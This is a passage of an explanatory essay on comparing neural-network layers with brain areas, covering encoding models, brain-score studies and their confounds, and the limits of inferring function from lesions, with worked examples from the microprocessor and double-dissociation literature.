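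An animal can sometimes make a decision before it knows which movement will report it. Sharath Bennur and Joshua Gold (2011) had monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, sometimes before showing them which eye movement would report which answer. Some cells in the parietal cortex reflected the judgement before the monkey could know which movement to make, so there was something like a separate stage between perceiving and acting. A person who reads a question on Monday and answers it on Friday is an even clearer case. The order of perceiving, thinking and acting therefore seems to come from the demands of certain tasks rather than from a fixed route through the brain's parts.

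The three traditional terms differ in how useful they are for describing a neural network. "Motor" has the strongest support, because motor areas have an orderly map, stimulating them produces movement, and damaging them causes specific deficits. "Sensory" is also well founded for the areas where signals from the eyes, ears and skin arrive, as long as it doesn't imply that those areas carry nothing else. "Association" mostly means "the rest", which includes face areas, a language network and much else that has little in common. Describing a "reasoning cortex" between a sensory end and a motor end therefore relies on the vaguest of the three terms, and on a sequence that is a simplification even for the brain of a mouse turning a wheel.

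## Matching network layers to brain areas

To compare a network with the brain, neuroscientists can present the same pictures or sentences to people and to the network, then work out which layer best predicts the activity of each brain area. If early layers best predict sensory areas and later layers best predict association areas, then "sensory" and "association" describe a measured correspondence with the brain as well as a position in the network.

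Researchers have found roughly this order in vision many times since 2014. The results for language conflict, and features as simple as sentence length account for much of the networks' success at predicting brain activity.

### How an encoding model works

An encoding model is a regression that predicts measured brain activity from a network's activations. For example, to test how well layer 2 of a vision network predicts activity in one area of visual cortex, researchers show a person many images in a scanner, run the same images through the network and record the layer's activations. They then use most of the images, the training set, to fit a weight for each unit so that the weighted sum of activations comes close to the area's response.

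A layer can have thousands of units, while a scanning session may yield only a few hundred responses, so an ordinary regression could fit the training set perfectly by chance. Researchers usually prevent this with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. It chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ(response − prediction)² + λ · Σw²

where a larger λ means a stronger penalty. For a single unit with activation x and response y, both measured from their averages, the solution is w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ).

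In an invented example, a unit's activations on four training images are −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the area's responses are −3, −1, 1 and 3. Then Σxy is 14 and Σx² is 10, so the weight is 14/10 = 1.4 without a penalty and 14/(10 + 4) = 1 with λ = 4. On three held-out images, the activations are −1, 0 and 1, so the predictions with a weight of 1 are the same. If the measured responses are −1, 1 and 0, the correlation between prediction and response is 0.5.

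Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because brain measurements are noisy. Researchers estimate the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach, called the noise ceiling, by showing the same images repeatedly or by predicting one person's responses from other people's. They then divide the model's correlation by this ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.625, a correlation of 0.5 becomes a score of 0.8.

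They do this for every layer and every area, and assign each area the layer with the highest score:

| | Ceiling | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area A, correlation | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 | |
| Area A, score | | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Area B, correlation | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 | |
| Area B, score | | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 6 |

Dividing by the ceiling makes the two areas comparable, but it can't change which layer scores highest within an area. Layers 6 and 10 are nearly tied in area B, which the last column doesn't show.

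### Layers and areas in vision

In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. The top layer of their best network predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage in recognising objects, and intermediate layers predicted activity in V4, an earlier area. *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Güçlü and van Gerven, 2014) reported a similar gradient in people. According to *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026), the study found that lower layers corresponded to V1, V2 and V3, where visual signals first reach the cortex, and deeper layers to V4 and the lateral occipital cortex.

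Researchers had trained these networks to recognise objects and used the brain recordings only in the final regression. Training on brain data therefore can't explain why the order of the layers matched the order of the brain areas.

In 2018 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues turned such comparisons into a public benchmark, Brain-Score. It combines tests of behaviour with tests of how well a network predicts neural responses, and it gives separate scores for V1, V2, V4 and IT, as *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) describes. For each area, it uses only the best-matching layer. A network whose layers matched the areas in the wrong order could in principle score highly, so a high score is not evidence that the layers follow the order of the brain areas.

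Studies that compare all of a network's layers find that lower layers match early visual cortex and higher layers match later areas. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) found this order in every network tested. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that the pattern agrees strongly between two large sets of brain scans. Part of that agreement comes from comparing whole curves of scores across the layers, which can look alike even when they peak at somewhat different depths. The order is therefore more reliable than the exact layer assigned to an area.

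Units in deeper layers of a convolutional network respond to larger parts of the image, even without training. This alone might explain why later visual areas match deeper layers. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* tested this with networks of the same design trained on different tasks. For most tasks, V4 matched a deeper layer than V1 did. But both areas matched the same layer in a network with random weights, and in networks trained to find edges, solve jigsaws or locate vanishing points. The design alone therefore doesn't produce the order, and training doesn't produce it for every task.

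This is good evidence that early layers of many vision networks share a level of visual detail with early visual cortex. But V1, V4 and IT all belong to the visual system, so the finding doesn't support calling any layers "reasoning" or "motor". It also doesn't extend to language models. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared people looking at scenes with vision models given the same images and language models given captions. Only the vision models showed the progression from early to late. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" already describes the picture in terms of objects, so it may contain nothing for an early visual area to match.

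### Bowers and the photographs

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made the best-known case against these comparisons in 2022, in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*. Benchmarks mostly use images in which many properties vary together. A photograph of an elephant shows both the animal's shape and the texture of its skin, so a network that responds to the texture can predict activity in a brain area that responds to the shape. Bowers and colleagues argued that researchers should vary one property at a time, as psychologists do, and that networks often fail such tests.

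Robert Geirhos and colleagues had already run an experiment of this kind, using pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly classified these pictures by shape, while standard networks trained on photographs mostly used texture.

In published replies, James DiCarlo, Yamins and others agreed that such experiments are valuable but wanted to add them to the common benchmarks. They argued that vision science needs models that can predict a response to any image, and that a network's failures are a reason to build a better one. In another reply, Tal Golan and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so a network's failure refutes one hypothesis but not the whole approach.

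Both replies reasonably defend research with networks, but neither makes it safe to infer what a layer does from the brain area whose activity it predicts. That inference is the key step in describing layers as sensory, integrative or motor.

A 2019 experiment addresses Bowers's objection more directly. Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and DiCarlo used a network fitted to V4 neurons in monkeys to design unnatural images that activated the neurons more strongly than natural images did. If the network had relied only on properties that happen to occur together in photographs, it should have done badly at this. But the result still only concerns which images excite V4, and two very different mechanisms could respond to the same images.

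### Language and the middle layers

In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues extended the method to language. They compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings and found that GPT2-XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model from 2019, predicted the recordings best. In one dataset it explained all the variance that the noise ceiling allowed. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict the recordings better, so the researchers suggested that the brain's language system may be built for prediction.

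Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, studied a larger group of 102 volunteers. Each read isolated Dutch sentences in one session of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, and another of magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records magnetic fields outside the head and is much faster. The ninth layer of a 12-layer transformer predicted the fMRI responses with an average correlation of 0.048. The ceiling, estimated by predicting each person's responses from other people's, was only 0.060, so the normalised score is 0.8. For MEG the layer reached 0.041 against a ceiling of 0.020, which would be a score of about 2. A ceiling estimated from other people misses whatever is particular to one person's recording, so a model that reaches "100% of the explainable variance" may still leave some variance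 to explain.

The two researchers then trained 36 transformers with between 4 and 12 layers. In all of them, the middle layers predicted brain activity better than the input and output layers did. This differs from vision, where layers at different depths best predict different brain areas.

Caucheteux and King found a sequence of stages after each word appeared, but only by combining two networks. A network trained to recognise written characters best predicted activity in early visual cortex, at around 100 milliseconds. The transformer's word vectors improved predictions most at about 400 milliseconds, and its middle layer at about a second. The sensory stage therefore came from the vision network rather than from an early transformer layer.

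Studies differ on which middle layer best predicts brain recordings. For GPT2-XL, *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (2023) found that layer 7 best predicted MEG recordings, while studies using other recordings found that layer 16, 21 or 22 did.

*What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) recorded people's brain activity during conversation and again found that it best matched the intermediate layers, in three recent models. While people listened, the match with primary auditory cortex also rose a second time near the output layers. Calling late layers "motor" does not explain this second rise, because primary auditory cortex is the first area of the cortex to receive sound.

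### Depth and timing

Layers might correspond to successive stages in how a language area processes a word, rather than to different places in the brain. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, tested this with electrodes on the surface of the brain. Nine epilepsy patients, who had the electrodes for medical reasons, listened to a 30-minute podcast. For every layer of GPT2-XL, the researchers fitted a separate regression at each 25-millisecond step from two seconds before a word to two seconds after it, then identified when each layer best predicted the recorded activity.

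In the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, deeper layers peaked later, with a correlation of 0.85 between layer number and peak time. The correlation was 0.92 and 0.93 in two language areas of the temporal lobe, but a third, close to auditory cortex, had no clear order. In the temporal pole, the peak moved from about 100 milliseconds before the word began for layer 1 to about 400 milliseconds after for layer 48.

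Here, activity within single brain areas matches the whole sequence of layers in order. The same patch of cortex matches an early layer at one moment and a late layer half a second later, so it would be odd to name either layer after that patch. Goldstein and colleagues similarly conclude that each area may do over time, by feeding activity back into the same circuit, what the transformer does across its layers.

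The order of the layers might match the timing of brain activity simply because the layers move from one word to the next, and people also hear words in order. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026) notes that in a left-to-right model, information about the current token fades with depth while information about the next one builds up. Goldstein and colleagues tested a version of this explanation by building 10,000 sets of fake layers, each a blend of the first and last real ones. The real layers followed the timing more closely. This rules out an even blend of two words as the explanation, but a network could move from one word to the next less evenly.

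In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) tested whether deeper layers match later brain responses in 22 models, using MEG recordings of three people as they each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. Averaged over nine of the models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the timing of the brain response it best matched was 0.99. Untrained versions of the models didn't show this pattern. In Pythia, a family of models trained identically at different sizes, the correlation rose from 0.44 in the smallest to 0.96 in the largest. The pattern also held for words the model predicted poorly, so successful next-word prediction doesn't explain it.

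A correlation of 0.99 shows that the layers peak in the right order, but the differences between their peak times can still be small. Nine layers that peaked at 400, 401, 402 milliseconds and so on would give a correlation of exactly 1.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, looked for a progression of layers from sensory to association cortex and didn't find one. They used fMRI scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French, divided each brain into 416 regions, and compared these with the 12 layers of multilingual BERT. Most pairs of layers predicted most regions about equally well. Some regions had a clear best-predicting layer, but these layers didn't follow the sensory-to-association progression, and the regions with a stable best layer in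 one language were not the ones with a stable best layer in another.

When Yang and colleagues compared the model's activations directly, layers became less alike the further apart they were. The information that the regression links to brain activity must therefore be preserved through most of those changes. Word meaning is a plausible candidate, since transformers keep much of it at every depth.

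Yang and colleagues' design may have hidden some of the order in how layers map onto the cortex. They gave the model one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average, and BERT reads a sentence in both directions. Raugel and colleagues found that the link between layer depth and the timing of brain responses was weak in models that read in both directions and in models given little context. fMRI is also too slow to separate stages a few hundred milliseconds apart. But Yang and colleagues also tried GPT-2 and Mistral, which read left to right, and neither showed a simple progression across the cortex. These results suggest that depth in a language model is a better guide to when the brain responds than to where.

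### A cortex in every block

Most of these studies use one vector per layer, the residual stream between one block and the next. Chen and Sivakumar (2026), in *The Mind's Transformer*, extracted 13 intermediate states from every block of 21 language models, including states within the attention step and the MLP, an approach they call "computational neuroanatomy". For over 90% of the voxels (small cubes of scanned tissue) in sensory and language regions, some intermediate state predicted activity better than the usual vector did. Early attention states matched sensory cortex, and later MLP states matched association areas.

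Noise alone could produce a figure close to the 90%. If the usual vector were one of 13 equally good candidates and noise determined which scored best, another would beat it 12 times out of 13, or 92% of the time. But noise would not make the best-scoring vector depend on anatomy, so the match between kinds of state and kinds of cortex is the more interesting finding.

This finding makes it hard to divide a whole network into sensory and association layers. A model repeats its block dozens of times, so if the order runs from sensory to association within a block, layer 5 and layer 50 each contain both.

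### Sentence length, word position and German

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the three language datasets that Schrimpf's group had used to test how much of GPT2-XL's success simpler features could explain, in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*. In the main dataset, people read short passages in a scanner, one sentence at a time. Earlier studies had randomly divided the sentences into training and held-out sets. But brain activity changes slowly, so scans of neighbouring sentences resemble each other. If sentences 1 and 3 are in the training set, a regression can do well on sentence 2 using only information about which passage it comes from.

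To see how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features that contained no language and recorded only which passage a scan belonged to and which scans were close together in time. When the scans were divided at random, these features beat GPT2-XL and accounted for 81.5% of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in another.

Middle layers ranked last, behind early and late layers, when the researchers split the data at random, but first when they held out whole passages. Assigning layers to brain areas based on the random split would therefore have produced a map that reflected how the data were split.

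Schrimpf's group had found that transformers with random weights predict brain activity surprisingly well, which led to speculation that the design itself is brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues also showed that two features, a sentence's length and its place in the passage, accounted for at least 98% of what an untrained GPT2-XL explained. The untrained network encodes both features incidentally. Its first MLP tends to give every word's vector a small positive average, so when researchers add up a sentence's word vectors, longer sentences get larger totals. The vectors that mark position give sentences at the same place in a passage similar representations.

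For the trained model, they added a fixed vector for each word, which stays the same whatever the context:

| Features | Share of GPT2-XL's explained variance, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| Plus fixed word vectors | 81% | 90% |
| Plus word senses | 86% | 93% |
| Plus sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

In a second dataset, recorded with electrodes, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82% of what GPT2-XL explained. In the third, GPT2-XL did not predict brain activity better than chance.

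Position may matter for one of Chen and Sivakumar's results too. Many current models mark a word's place by rotating the vectors that attention compares. With this rotation, one group of attention states best explained 74% of auditory cortex activity, compared with 8% without it. Chen and Sivakumar present this as biological support for the method. It might also mean that activity in auditory cortex changes steadily as speech goes on, which could be tested easily with a plain count of words.

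Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets contain few recordings per person and that complex features might show a larger advantage with more data. Other studies suggest that context helps explain brain activity. In the inferior frontal cortex, Caucheteux and King's middle layer scored 0.016 higher than the word vectors, a large gain given a ceiling of about 0.06. Yang and colleagues found 46 regions where the last layer of BERT explained activity that its input vectors couldn't, and none where the reverse was true. Yet FastText, an older system with one fixed vector per word, matched or beat BERT overall in all three languages.

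Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, took aim at the idea that language models fit the brain because both predict the next word. They scored 97 sets of features, taken from language models, translation systems and grammar taggers, on how well each predicted the brain activity of five people listening to stories. The better a set was at predicting the next word, the better it predicted the brain, with a correlation of 0.847. But two other measures did about as well:

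- How useful a set was for reconstructing the other 96 correlated at 0.864 with its brain score.
- How useful it was for reconstructing the features of an English-to-German translator correlated at 0.780.

Antonello and Huth think that features useful for one language task tend to be useful for many, including predicting brain scans. So if features used to translate English into German also predict English speakers' brain scans, that doesn't show that these people understand stories by translating them into German, which none of the five people scanned spoke fluently.

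Antonello and Huth also compared layers of GPT-2 Small, which has 12. The last layer is the best at predicting the next word, but it explained no significant brain activity beyond what layer 9 explained, anywhere in the cortex they tested. Supporters of predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input, can answer that the brain predicts meanings rather than particular words. Antonello and Huth find that plausible but too vague to test until someone says how to measure it.

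### Putting a known network in place of the brain

No one knows the brain's true mechanism, so researchers can't check whether a model that scores high on similarity to the brain shares that mechanism. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, got around this by replacing the brain recordings with activations from artificial networks whose design they knew. They then tested whether the usual comparisons, including linear encoding models and the CKA measure that Anthropic applied to Claude's layers, would identify the right design. Success varied a good deal and depended heavily on factors unrelated to the design, such as the choice of images. The scores were also of limited use for identifying broader features of an architecture.

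*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) reports a similar test with a simulated zebrafish, whose circuit runs from the eyes to the parts that control movement. An automated search found models that predicted held-out activity extremely well but failed on new kinds of stimuli, because they had learned statistical shortcuts instead of the circuit. When the researchers supplied information about the circuit's structure, the search could recover the mechanism. The method can therefore work, but in this case it needed knowledge of the wiring and tests on unfamiliar stimuli, and studies comparing language models with the brain rarely have both.

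### A "connectome" for Gemma

A connectome is a map of the connections in a nervous system. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, Deng and Jin compared the network structure of two small versions of Google's Gemma 3 with that of the cortex, without using brain recordings. Instead of individual neurons, they used features from transcoders, which re-express an MLP's computation as a large set of patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. Each layer had 16,384 features. They linked features that tended to be active together across a million tokens of web text.

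The resulting graphs had four properties that neuroscientists report in the cortex: they were "small-world", they divided into communities, they had a few hubs with very many links, and their functional links differed from their structural ones. Deng and Jin conclude that training on next-token prediction pushes transformers towards an organisation that quantitatively parallels that of the cortex.

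A small-world network combines short paths between any two nodes with a lot of local clustering. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) gives the usual formula for clustering around a node i with d neighbours, e pairs of which are themselves linked:

C(i) = 2e / (d(d − 1))

A feature with 4 neighbours has 6 possible pairs of neighbours. If 3 of those pairs are linked, the feature's clustering coefficient, C, is 0.5. Researchers average C over all features and compare the result with the average for random graphs in which each feature keeps its number of links.

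When Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz introduced small-world networks in 1998, their three examples were the nervous system of a worm, the power grid of the western United States and film actors linked by appearing in the same film. The average clustering among the actors was 0.79, against 0.00027 in a comparable random graph. Since the actor network passes the small-world test, passing it does not show that a network is organised like a cortex.

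Linking things that are active together makes clustering even easier to get. If feature A correlates at 0.9 with B, and B at 0.9 with C, then A and C must correlate at

0.9 × 0.9 − √((1 − 0.81)(1 − 0.81)) = 0.62

or more. The triangle closes by arithmetic, with no need for any circuit that joins A to C. Brain networks built from correlated activity have the same problem.

The rest of the network structure may come from the training text. In 2001, Ramon Ferrer i Cancho and Ricard Solé linked English words that occur close together and found that they formed a small-world graph with a few very large hubs. Features for "Paris", "France" and "Eiffel Tower" will likewise be active in the same passages in any model that represents them, because people write about them together. Claims about hubs also need careful testing. Neuroscientists and others often call networks with hubs "scale-free", meaning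 that the number of links per node follows a particular mathematical curve, but when Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset tested nearly a thousand networks in 2019, only about 4% showed strong evidence of that curve.

To test how much of the parallel with the cortex is real, researchers could build the same graph from the words of the web text, from a Gemma with random weights, and from a trained network that handles something other than language. If all three graphs have the four properties, researchers can learn little about Gemma or the cortex from them. Deng and Jin also found that groups of features run from tokenization through syntax and meaning to the forms of words. This more specific result is probably more useful, and it doesn't depend on a comparison with the brain.

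### From shared information to shared role

People usually defend brain scores by arguing that systems under pressure to do the same difficult task will arrive at similar representations. This has some experimental support. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (Sourati, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes using prompts or extra training to turn three language models into "experts" in six domains, such as numbers, space and social life. The researchers checked whether each expert best predicted activity in the brain regions that earlier studies associate with its domain. Matched experts ranked above chance in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and significantly above chance in 12. Controls such as a prompt to be an expert on restoring vintage typewriters didn't have the same effect.

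Brain scores can reflect the kind of information a network is handling, not only sentence length. But a model that is mainly processing numbers will hold more information about them, as will a brain region involved in calculation. Both can hold this information even if they work differently, one by multiplying and the other by looking up the answer.

The regression can't distinguish these cases because its score doesn't depend on how a layer arranges its information across units. Suppose a layer in one network has two units with activations a and b, and a layer in another network has units with activations a + b and a − b. A prediction of 3a + b from the first layer can be written as 2(a + b) + (a − b) using the second, and any other weighted sum can be converted in the same way. Both layers therefore get the same score in every brain area, apart from the effects of the penalty on large weights,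 even though no unit in one does what a unit in the other does.

A transformer's residual stream can also make matches between layers and brain areas misleading, because it carries information forward to later layers. If layer 5 computes that a sentence is about a dog, a regression may decode that information most easily at layer 20. Layer 20 would then be the best match for the brain area that recognises dogs, and someone might name it after that area, even though it played no part in recognising the dog.

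The layer that best predicts a brain area's activity shares information with that area. To show that the layer also plays the same role, researchers would have to disturb it and find that the network loses the same abilities people lose when that area is damaged. They would also have to find that disturbing other layers has a different effect.

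## Lesion studies on a microprocessor whose workings are known

Damaging a layer is a better test of its role than matching its activity to a brain area, but it requires inferring function from damage, and in a brain nobody can check that inference against a known answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tested the inference, along with other standard neuroscience methods, on a machine that engineers understand completely.

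Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, of the Atari game console. Other people had already dissolved the casing of several chips in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, tiny electrical switches. A simulation built from this wiring diagram can run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated the games as three behaviours of an animal, but the simulated console had no joystick, so the games only started up and ran without a player.

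Electrical engineering students learn how such a chip works without reference to any game. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the numbers in two registers, which are small stores for single numbers. An arithmetic unit does the adding with adders for single binary digits. These adders are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

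### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it permanently on. They counted a game as no longer working if the chip failed to draw the game's first frame.

| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

By the usual reasoning, a transistor is a "Donkey Kong transistor" if damaging it stops Donkey Kong but leaves the other two games running. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors implement simple functions such as addition, which any program can use, and Donkey Kong is a list of instructions in memory.

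Two invented games show how a general-purpose part can look specific to one game. While starting up, game A adds 1 + 1 (001 + 001 in binary) and game B adds 5 + 2 (101 + 010). The chip has to carry a digit in game A, because both numbers end in 1, but not in game B, where the numbers never have a 1 in the same place.

| | Game A: 1 + 1 | Game B: 5 + 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact adder | 2 | 7 |
| Carry circuit broken | 0 | 7 |
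| First number's "fours" digit always read as 0 | 2 | 3 |

Two faults in a single circuit that only does addition produce a double dissociation. One fault stops game A but not game B, and the other does the reverse.

Jonas and Kording's lesion tests were also crude. A fault that garbled the picture without preventing it would have counted as having no effect. And a transistor stuck on may do harm by sending signals at the wrong times rather than by failing to make its normal contribution.

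### Recording from the chip

Recordings of the chip's activity were no more helpful. Jonas and Kording computed tuning curves, which relate a neuron's activity to some property of a stimulus. They treated each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse, then compared how often a transistor had just switched with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightnesses, but the five they present as examples have no direct role in setting the brightness. The brightness and the transistors' activity were probably related because both changed as the game moved from one stage to the next.

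Although correlations between transistors were mostly weak, Jonas and Kording badly mispredicted how often many transistors would switch together when they assumed that the transistors were independent. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in recordings from neurons and hoped to use it to learn how neurons interact. The chip produced nearly the same statistics with very simple interactions.

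Some of the other methods gave correct results about the chip. One was Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another. It correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the influence in the opposite direction. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, and some of these closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These results show that the chip has a rhythm and alternates between two states, but not how it adds two numbers.

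### The missing premise

The inference from lesions goes like this:

1. The system cannot do task T without part P.
2. It can do task U without part P.
3. Therefore P performs T.

The conclusion follows only with a further premise. *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* gives the traditional premise that the mind consists of discrete components, each with its own function, and that damage can affect one component while leaving the rest intact. The chip does have discrete components, but the argument also requires that performing T is the function of one of them, and running Donkey Kong is not the function of any single component.

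Without that premise, the researcher can conclude only that, in the conditions tested, damage to P disrupts something that T depends on and U does not. That could be an operation P carries out, a signal that merely passes through P, or activity elsewhere that the damage has upset. For the broken carry circuit, this weaker conclusion is true and useful, because adding 1 + 1 depends on something that adding 5 + 2 does not, though the researcher still has to find out what that is.

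The psychologist Nick Chater similarly concludes that a double dissociation can't be used as a general rule for discovering modules, but he still treats dissociations as useful evidence. Some people with brain damage can read most familiar words but not invented ones. Although this is only a single dissociation, it counts against any model of reading that can't reproduce it.

### Concrete and abstract words

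Lesion results can mislead in a trained network as they can in a designed machine like the adder. Neuropsychologists have described two patients with opposite reading problems. One, CAV, read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while the other, PW, read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. These results could easily be taken as evidence that the brain has a separate system for each kind of word.

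Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, reported the same pattern in an artificial network that he and Tim Shallice trained to pronounce words by way of their meanings. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes the network's design. Thirty-two units represent letters and connect through ten hidden units to 98 units that represent features of meaning. Another ten "clean-up" units exchange signals with the meaning units to turn an approximate meaning into the exact one. Further layers turn the meaning into sounds.

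The network learned 40 words, using the same units and connections for all of them. The only built-in difference was that concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words. When Plaut removed connections between the letters and the hidden units, the network lost mainly abstract words, which have few features for the clean-up units to work with and so depend more on an accurate signal from the letters. Removing connections to the clean-up units caused it to lose mainly concrete words, because their richer meanings relied more on clean-up.

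Bullinaria doesn't dispute this result, but he thinks the disagreement is only about what to call a module. The two sites contribute in different proportions to the two kinds of word, so someone could call them modules. But one module would pass on a signal and the other would correct it, whereas the patients' scores seemed to suggest one module for abstract words and another for concrete words.

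Damage at a single site can also produce both patterns. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, trained a simpler network in which letters connect directly to meanings and the meaning units connect to one another. They made ten copies of each of ten trained networks and removed random connections, giving 100 simulated patients. Removing 10% to 80% of the connections between letters and meanings usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies showed the opposite pattern. Damage to the connections among the meaning units caused disproportionate harm only to concrete words.

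Malharin and colleagues treat one case in each direction as enough for a double dissociation, as many neuropsychologists do. This standard is easy to meet, because some of 100 randomly damaged networks will deviate from the average in either direction. But studies of patients have the same problem if researchers pick the two most striking cases. Plaut raises the same concern about single-patient studies, because equally large lesions to his network had widely varying effects.

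A small network is especially prone to such accidents because each unit carries a large share of the signal. Bullinaria found that apparent double dissociations in small networks disappeared when he made the networks larger, and Plaut's hidden and clean-up layers had only ten units each. Larger networks can still produce them. Bullinaria trained a network with 100 hidden units on patterns that followed a rule and on exceptions, showing it the exceptions about 30 times as often as the regular patterns. Light damage mostly destroyed the regular patterns, while heavy damage mostly destroyed the exceptions. By carefully choosing the amounts of two types of damage, he obtained a full double dissociation in a network with no division between rules and exceptions. He had to balance the training frequencies to get this result, but irregular words in real languages also tend to be common.

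### Four shared units

The same thing can happen in an invented network with only four hidden units that all contribute to both task A and task B. The network gets a task right if the signals for the correct answer add up to at least 9.

| | Signal for task A | Signal for task B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Unit 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Unit 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Unit 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

Removing units gives these results:

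| Removed | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 12 − 4 = 8, fails | 12 − 2 = 10, succeeds |
| Unit 4 | 12 − 2 = 10, succeeds | 12 − 4 = 8, fails |
| Unit 2 or unit 3 | 12 − 3 = 9, succeeds | 12 − 3 = 9, succeeds |
| Units 2 and 3 | 12 − 6 = 6, fails | 12 − 6 = 6, fails |

Units 2 and 3 together supply half the signal for each task, and unit 1 supplies only a third of the signal for task A. Yet someone who removed one unit at a time would conclude that unit 1 performs task A, unit 4 performs task B, and units 2 and 3 do nothing. The experiment correctly shows that unit 1 contributes more to A than to B, but the pass mark makes this modest difference look like a complete division of labour.

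### When damage spreads

In this example, the surviving units send exactly the same signals as before. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, calls this the "locality" assumption and argues that it is probably wrong for the brain in general. She argues that inferences from brain damage become more plausible when researchers assume that the parts interact.

One of her three cases concerns patients who lose knowledge of living things but keep most of their knowledge of objects such as tools. If the effects of damage are local, this pattern suggests that the brain has a separate store for living things. Farah and James McClelland had built a network that separated visual from functional knowledge, but not living things from other objects. Damaging its visual units harmed knowledge of living things more, because most of that knowledge was visual. It also harmed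 functional knowledge of living things, because the functional units, though intact, depended on support from the visual ones.

Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, asked in what sense such models break the assumption. The question matters because each surviving unit still combines its inputs by the same rule, and only the inputs have changed. But a change in the surviving units' activity is enough to make a lesion hard to interpret.

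A second lesion can undo the effect of the first. In 1966, the neuroscientist James Sprague reported that cats stopped responding to objects on one side after losing visual cortex, but began responding again after further damage to the midbrain. The first lesion alone would suggest that the cats needed the missing cortex to respond, but their recovery after the second shows that they did not.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, looked for such effects in a small network that played Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. Removing neuron 0 and all eleven of its connections hardly affected the score. Yet cutting only one of those connections, from the neuron back to itself, did more damage than cutting any other connection in the network. Presumably a neuron can do more harm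 by sending the wrong signals than by sending none.

They then removed many different combinations of neurons and calculated each neuron's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing credit among members of a group. For task A in the four-unit example, the calculation adds the four units one at a time, in each of the 24 possible orders, and credits the unit whose addition first makes the task succeed. Success requires unit 1 and any two others, so unit 1 gets the credit whenever it is added third or last, which happens in 12 orders. Each of the other units gets the credit in 4 orders. The Shapley values are therefore 1/2 for unit 1 and 1/6 for each of the others, whereas removing single units gave units 2, 3 and 4 no credit.

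By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important neuron in the Space Invaders network. The computation required grows quickly with the number of units. Even 20 units have more than a million combinations, so Fakhar and Hilgetag used a random sample. A Shapley value measures how much a part contributes to a score but doesn't identify the operation the part carries out.

### What a chip can't show about a trained network

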